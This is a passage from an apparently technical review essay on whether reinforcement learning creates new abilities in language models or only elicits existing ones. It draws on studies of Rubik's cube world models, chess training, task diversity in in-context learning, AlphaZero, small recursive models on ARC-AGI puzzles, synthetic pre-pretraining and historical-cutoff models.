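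The evidence for the second measure is weaker. Models that had seen F and 300 combinations scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. The test for component skills had therefore failed to detect a skill the models had. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

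Still, Qu's account plausibly explains the earlier conflict. Yuan and colleagues' models may have occasionally produced a correct combination by chance, while the models in *Select and Improve* did not. Testing this would require measuring how often each set of models solved its training problems before reinforcement learning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, express a similar distinction with a formula that resembles free energy in physics. If training maximises reward but penalises distance from the base model, the ideal result is

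q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability of writing y, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β = 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148. An answer with a probability of 1% rises to 60%, but one with a probability of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%.

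Li and Liu use "elicitation" for training that makes a behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it within a practical number of attempts. They use "creation" for training that makes a behaviour possible within that limit for the first time. New behaviour can come from search, tools or new information, and both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can create it. The formula describes a single ideal update near the base model. Repeated training can go further, because an answer that was too rare to find at first may become common enough to reward later. Yue and colleagues trained without the penalty, so the formula doesn't directly explain their results.

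### A better representation of the cube

The results so far mainly concern which problems the models could solve. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) also tested how well models represented the problem internally, using a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The cube has about 3.7 million possible states, each solvable in at most 11 moves. They trained small transformers to predict an optimal series of moves from the colours of all 24 squares. The input doesn't show how the cube looks after each move, so the transformer has to work this out.

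They compared three ways of training before reinforcement learning:

- predicting the next optimal move
- first learning to predict the colours of all 24 squares after random moves, and then learning to predict optimal moves
- learning to predict colours and optimal moves together

Linear probes recovered the state of the cube more accurately from the two kinds of network that had learned to predict colours. Gupta and colleagues then edited the activations to represent a different cube state that required different moves. The networks that had learned to predict colours were more likely to choose a good move for the new state, so they relied more on the representation.

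Reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the cube helped the networks also trained on colours more than the one trained on moves alone, especially on cubes many moves from being solved. Pretraining on colours worked better than learning colours and moves together. A plausible reason is that a network that represents the cube more accurately produces more successful long solutions, so there are more successes to reward during training.

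The networks pretrained on colours also trained on additional sequences, which could have helped in other ways. The networks that learned both tasks together improved too, and they are a fairer comparison because they saw the same cubes and solutions as the network trained on moves alone. But they received the correct colours as labels, which ordinary next-token prediction does not provide. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress on a single task. It supports the idea that better representations help reinforcement learning, but not that broad pretraining is needed to produce them.

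### Chess with and without chess pretraining

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. When they rewarded only the best move, two of the three models failed to learn. They then used a separate chess network to score each move by its estimated chance of winning, so that even mediocre moves earned some reward. This usually worked better, but accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%, compared with 66.5% for models that play at the level of a strong amateur. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise this limit.

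Hwang and colleagues blame weak prior knowledge of chess. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote the resulting position correctly. When choosing the better of two moves, none scored above 54% (guessing gives 50%). These results fit the explanation, but a single misplaced piece counted as a failure in the first test, and neither test involved looking at the activations. The study also didn't compare models with different amounts of chess in their pretraining.

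Reinforcement learning can improve some aspects of a model's chess play even when accuracy stops improving. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) found a similar plateau in accuracy with a model that reasons in its activations instead of in words, but reinforcement learning still reduced the model's illegal moves and stopped it from falsely claiming checkmate.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the chess pretraining in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, training models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude. Models pretrained on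 more games also improved faster with additional reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation, though it shows the value of more data from the domain itself rather than of broad data. The benefit of further pretraining also shrank as total compute grew. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

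Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could track how training changed the probability of each one. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves on these puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose in the larger models even as pass@1 improved. Pass@k can therefore stay flat even when a model finds new solutions, if losses on other problems cancel out the gains.

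The limits found in small models from 2025 do not apply to current systems. Models trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning settled long-open mathematical problems in 2026. In May, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Such a result doesn't show what each stage contributed. Even if a base model could write the same proof once in a billion attempts, a million attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing it.

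## Is broad data needed for new abilities?

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a network already trained on a great deal of text, which might suggest that any new ability requires broad data first. Some of the best controlled evidence for a version of this claim comes from networks that were never trained on text.

### How many tasks a network has to see

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each with a random list x and a result

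y = w · x + noise.

The transformer predicts each y from its x and the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks at random and pretrained the transformer only on those. In the main comparison, they kept the total at 128 million training sequences, so a larger M meant more variety but no more data.

They compared the transformer with two ideal strategies. One remembers the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples:

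ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Here, Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. No strategy does better on the training tasks. The other strategy is ridge regression, which fits w to the examples in the prompt without using the list of training tasks. It is the best strategy for new tasks.

For example, suppose each task is a single number w, σ² = 0.25, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the prompt comes from a new task, w = 2. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2, remembering gives an estimate of 1, because w = −1 fits far worse. More such examples don't change this estimate. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 8/4.25, or about 1.88, after four.

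With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it remembered them, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more sequences per task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data made the transformer worse at new tasks below the threshold and better at them above it, even though it still trained only on the same fixed list.

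This is surprising because the transformer could have reduced its training error further by memorizing the tasks. Too little training doesn't seem to explain the result. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move that threshold. The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

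The experiment separates the variety of data from the amount, which few studies of language models do. But all of its tasks are the same kind of problem, so it supports the need for variety within a domain but doesn't show that a network needs data from many domains. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

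For language models, the usual argument is that some abilities are emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that a model's abilities depend on its loss, a measure of how well it predicts its pretraining text, rather than on its size. They pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they were trained on.

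On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were exam questions and math word problems, with one set of each in English and one in Chinese. On these, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% (e^(−2.2)) for the correct next token.

Such jumps may come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises this objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of correct answers jumps from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

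Du and colleagues tested this on the exam questions by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option. This measure has no all-or-nothing cut-off, but it also began to improve only once the loss was low enough. The Brier score, another continuous measure, fell earlier. It sums the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better, but it can fall without any gain in knowledge. For example, with four options, a model that guesses with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

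This is good evidence that the metric did not create the jump on exam questions. It is weaker evidence about the word problems, where a model has to get several steps right and the objection is strongest.

Later work partly supports both sides. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in random seed fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even if each run changes abruptly.

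Even a real jump would not show that new abilities require broad data. Du and colleagues used a single broad corpus, so they varied how well models had learned from it but not how broad it was. Zhang and colleagues' small models, described earlier, learned to solve arithmetic word problems from generated problems alone, so at least some of these problems can be learned without broad text.

### Chess and Go from self-play

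AlphaZero is the clearest example of a program gaining new abilities without broad data. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained it from random weights and gave it the rules but no human games.

For each position, a network puts out a probability pₐ for every move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then uses the rules to explore promising lines of play and produces better move probabilities, πₐ. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

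(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third penalises large weights. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network over those four hours. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had also discovered the 12 most common human openings for itself.

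AlphaZero's skill is narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so nothing learned in chess carried over to Go. AlphaZero's search also had the advantage of using the exact rules to compute the position after each move, while Othello-GPT and the taxi model had to infer this from sequences of moves. And self-play provides feedback in every game, because even random play ends in a result, whereas random text almost never earns a reward.

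### Small networks that solve grid puzzles

Puzzles are a harder test of the idea that narrow training is enough, because each one may have a different rule. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark by François Chollet, a puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

In 2025, two small models did surprisingly well on these puzzles without pretraining on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and uses two networks that run at different speeds, a design its developers compare to the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

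TRM works with the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of intermediate numbers z. It repeats this cycle:

1. Update z six times, each time from x, y and the previous z.
2. Update y once, from z and the previous y.

Each round has three cycles, and the network runs up to 16 rounds per puzzle. Training corrects the answer after every round, so the network learns to improve partly wrong answers.

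The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, with two attempts allowed on ARC-AGI. "Single prediction" is a network that answers without these loops.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
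| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

For Sudoku, the small networks trained on only 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules, and were tested on 423,000. Each kind of puzzle needed its own trained network. The best design also differed by puzzle type, since the version of TRM that was strongest at Sudoku solved no mazes.

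### What drives the puzzle scores

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 percentage points of it. Repeatedly refining the answers mattered much more than HRM's architecture. Going from one round of refinement to two added 13 points, and going to eight doubled the score.

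Most importantly, when HRM answers a puzzle, its only input is the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the example pairs. It can apply the right rule because it has already trained on that puzzle's example pairs, labelled with the same number. This isn't cheating, because the training data doesn't include the correct answers to the test grids, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

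ARC Prize then trained HRM on only the example pairs from the 400 test puzzles, and its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore comes from learning the test puzzles' own rules, with some help from practice on other puzzles. An even narrower system, CompressARC, trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data. ARC Prize reported that it solved roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

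TRM depends on puzzle numbers too. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a published version of TRM fell from 40% to zero when given the wrong numbers. This is expected, because the number is the network's only information about which rule to use. The paper also found that 10.75 of those 40 points came from voting over 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of each puzzle. The answer after the first recursion step was already nearly as accurate as the final one, so recursion seems to help mainly during training.

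Loops may not be needed. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, ordinary transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training from scratch on one graphics card. The model also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles. Vakde notes that ARC-AGI requires very little prior knowledge and that the training puzzles contain every concept in the test. The benchmark therefore favours systems without broad data more than most tasks do.

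Narrow training can still produce rules that work beyond the training range. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fill in missing operators. Given "3 4 ? 5 ?" and the result 35, for example, the answer is + and ×, since (3 + 4) × 5 = 35. The training problems had results up to 101, and the harder test used results from 102 to 201. A network without loops solved 78.5% of new problems within the training range but only 7.5% beyond it. The best network with loops solved 96.3% within the range and 71.2% beyond it.

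That success depended on a detail of the training method. To save memory, training adjusts the weights using only some of the last loops. When a different selection of loops was used for these adjustments, with the same data and the same total number of loops, accuracy rose to 99.6% within the range but fell to 17.9% beyond it. The training method, as well as the breadth of the data, can therefore determine whether a network finds a general rule.

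The final 13.6-million-parameter design also solved 98.4% of the hard Sudokus, 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% of ARC-AGI-2.

### Where the puzzle benchmark stands now

Systems built on pretrained models now score far higher than networks trained without broad data. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the private test, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. The article also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Networks without broad data have therefore also improved a great deal since TRM's 7.8%.

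Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built one of the leading entries on a pretrained open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model write and test programs to transform the grids, and another step checks and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. We can't attribute its lead over the 76-million-parameter model to broad data alone, because its language model is about 2,300 times as large and can write and run code. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices for the system's performance.

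The same system also scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goal. It tries a few actions, forms hypotheses about the rules and writes what it has confirmed to files, without training any weights on the test games. HRM and TRM can't do this because they have to train on each new puzzle. Broad pretraining may matter most for this ability to work out a new task without further training. Raventós and colleagues' transformers also gained this ability from training on a greater variety of tasks.

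### Logic before language

Early training data can also help a network without containing any knowledge of the world. Several groups have trained language models on artificial data before text, a stage they call pre-pretraining. Such training should not help much if the important benefit of broad text is knowledge of places, people and objects.

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal logical derivations. The researchers collected 247 rules of inference and used a generator to build each derivation backwards from its conclusion. For example, to reach "Q or P", the generator can use the premises "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". It can then derive each of those from further premises. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and has to write the next step. The generator also copies each derivation with different symbols, so that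 only the structure stays constant.

Cheng and colleagues first trained the model, which had 254 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of derivations. They then discarded the output layer and the vectors for the logical symbols, kept the layers in between, and trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with models trained first on other artificial data and with one trained first on text.

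In the table below, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The skills include changing the form of words, answering questions about a passage and combining simple operations. The last column shows how much of its accuracy on these skills each model lost when the researchers removed 40% of its weights.

| Data before text | Final perplexity | Average over 17 skills | Loss of accuracy after removing weights |
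|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Sorting and other simple algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The model that began with logic needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80% accuracy than the model that began with text. At the end of training, its activations were still concentrated in fewer directions than the other model's.

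These results also limit the claim that loss determines ability. The model that began with brackets and the one that began with logic had the same perplexity, but their accuracy differed by 7 points. Du and colleagues made their claim only for models with the same corpus, design and way of dividing text into tokens. All four of these models met those conditions but differed in their earlier training.

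The size of the advantage is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues completed only one full run for each kind of data. They also kept only skills on which at least one model with artificial pre-pretraining had reached 80%, which favours those models over the one that began with text. None of the four models had derivations mixed into its text, so the experiment doesn't show that the derivations had to come first.

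Other kinds of artificial data have helped larger models. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used grids of cells that a small random neural network updates step by step. Starting with these patterns improved perplexity by up to 6% and made later training up to 1.6 times faster in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. The patterns also worked better than ordinary text as a first stage. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefits of such data persist after fine-tuning.

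It is less clear what the models learn from this data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) disputes in its title the suggestion that the data prepares them for grammar. Models may learn more general skills, such as keeping track of which symbols belong together and copying or combining them, which text also requires. Such a head start is not guaranteed, since language pretraining gave none on Othello.

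These experiments don't remove the need for text. A model can't learn where Malmö is from logical derivations, and all of Cheng and colleagues' models still needed tens of billions of tokens of text to learn most of their skills.

### Training only on text from before a discovery

It is hard to tell whether a modern model has worked something out or read it somewhere. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed avoiding this problem by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). Albert Einstein completed that theory of gravity in 1915, but much of what he needed was already in print by 1911, including special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

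*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cut-off date does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its developers used conventional software to turn scanned pages into text, because newer AI systems can insert modern facts as they transcribe.

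*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks in TypewriterLM, whose cut-off is 1913, and in other historical models, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One test asks questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after the cut-off suggests a leak. Another measures how well the models predict text about each event. Their predictions get worse around the cut-off date and stay worse afterwards, as expected if the models have not read about later events. The check is imperfect because a correct answer about an event before 1913 could still come from a modern account of it, and because a modern language model helped choose the events.

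These tests show whether a model's knowledge stops at its cut-off. Researchers need to know this before they can interpret a claim that the model derived a later discovery, but the tests don't measure whether it did.

A failure on Hassabis's test would be hard to interpret, because old text is scarce. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than 2% of the 15.1 trillion used in the first stage of training the largest K2-Horizon model, and a 1911 cut-off would leave even less. If abilities depend on reaching a low enough loss, a historical model might fail because it has too little data, not because this kind of system can't derive the theory. Another difficulty is that later ideas could leak in through post-training examples of reasoning written by people or models today, or through hints from researchers who already know the answer.

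Faisal says that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If so, current models have already passed a related test, because a proof that nobody had found can't have been in their training data. But mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely. To derive general relativity, a model would also have to decide which facts about gravity needed a new explanation and find the concepts to express it.

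Even a success would not show whether the model needed broad data. Researchers could test this by training one model on everything published before 1911 and another on the same amount of text from that period, but only physics and mathematics. If only the first could derive the theory, that would be strong evidence that the rest of the text had contributed. But there may be too little physics and mathematics from before 1911 to train the second model well.
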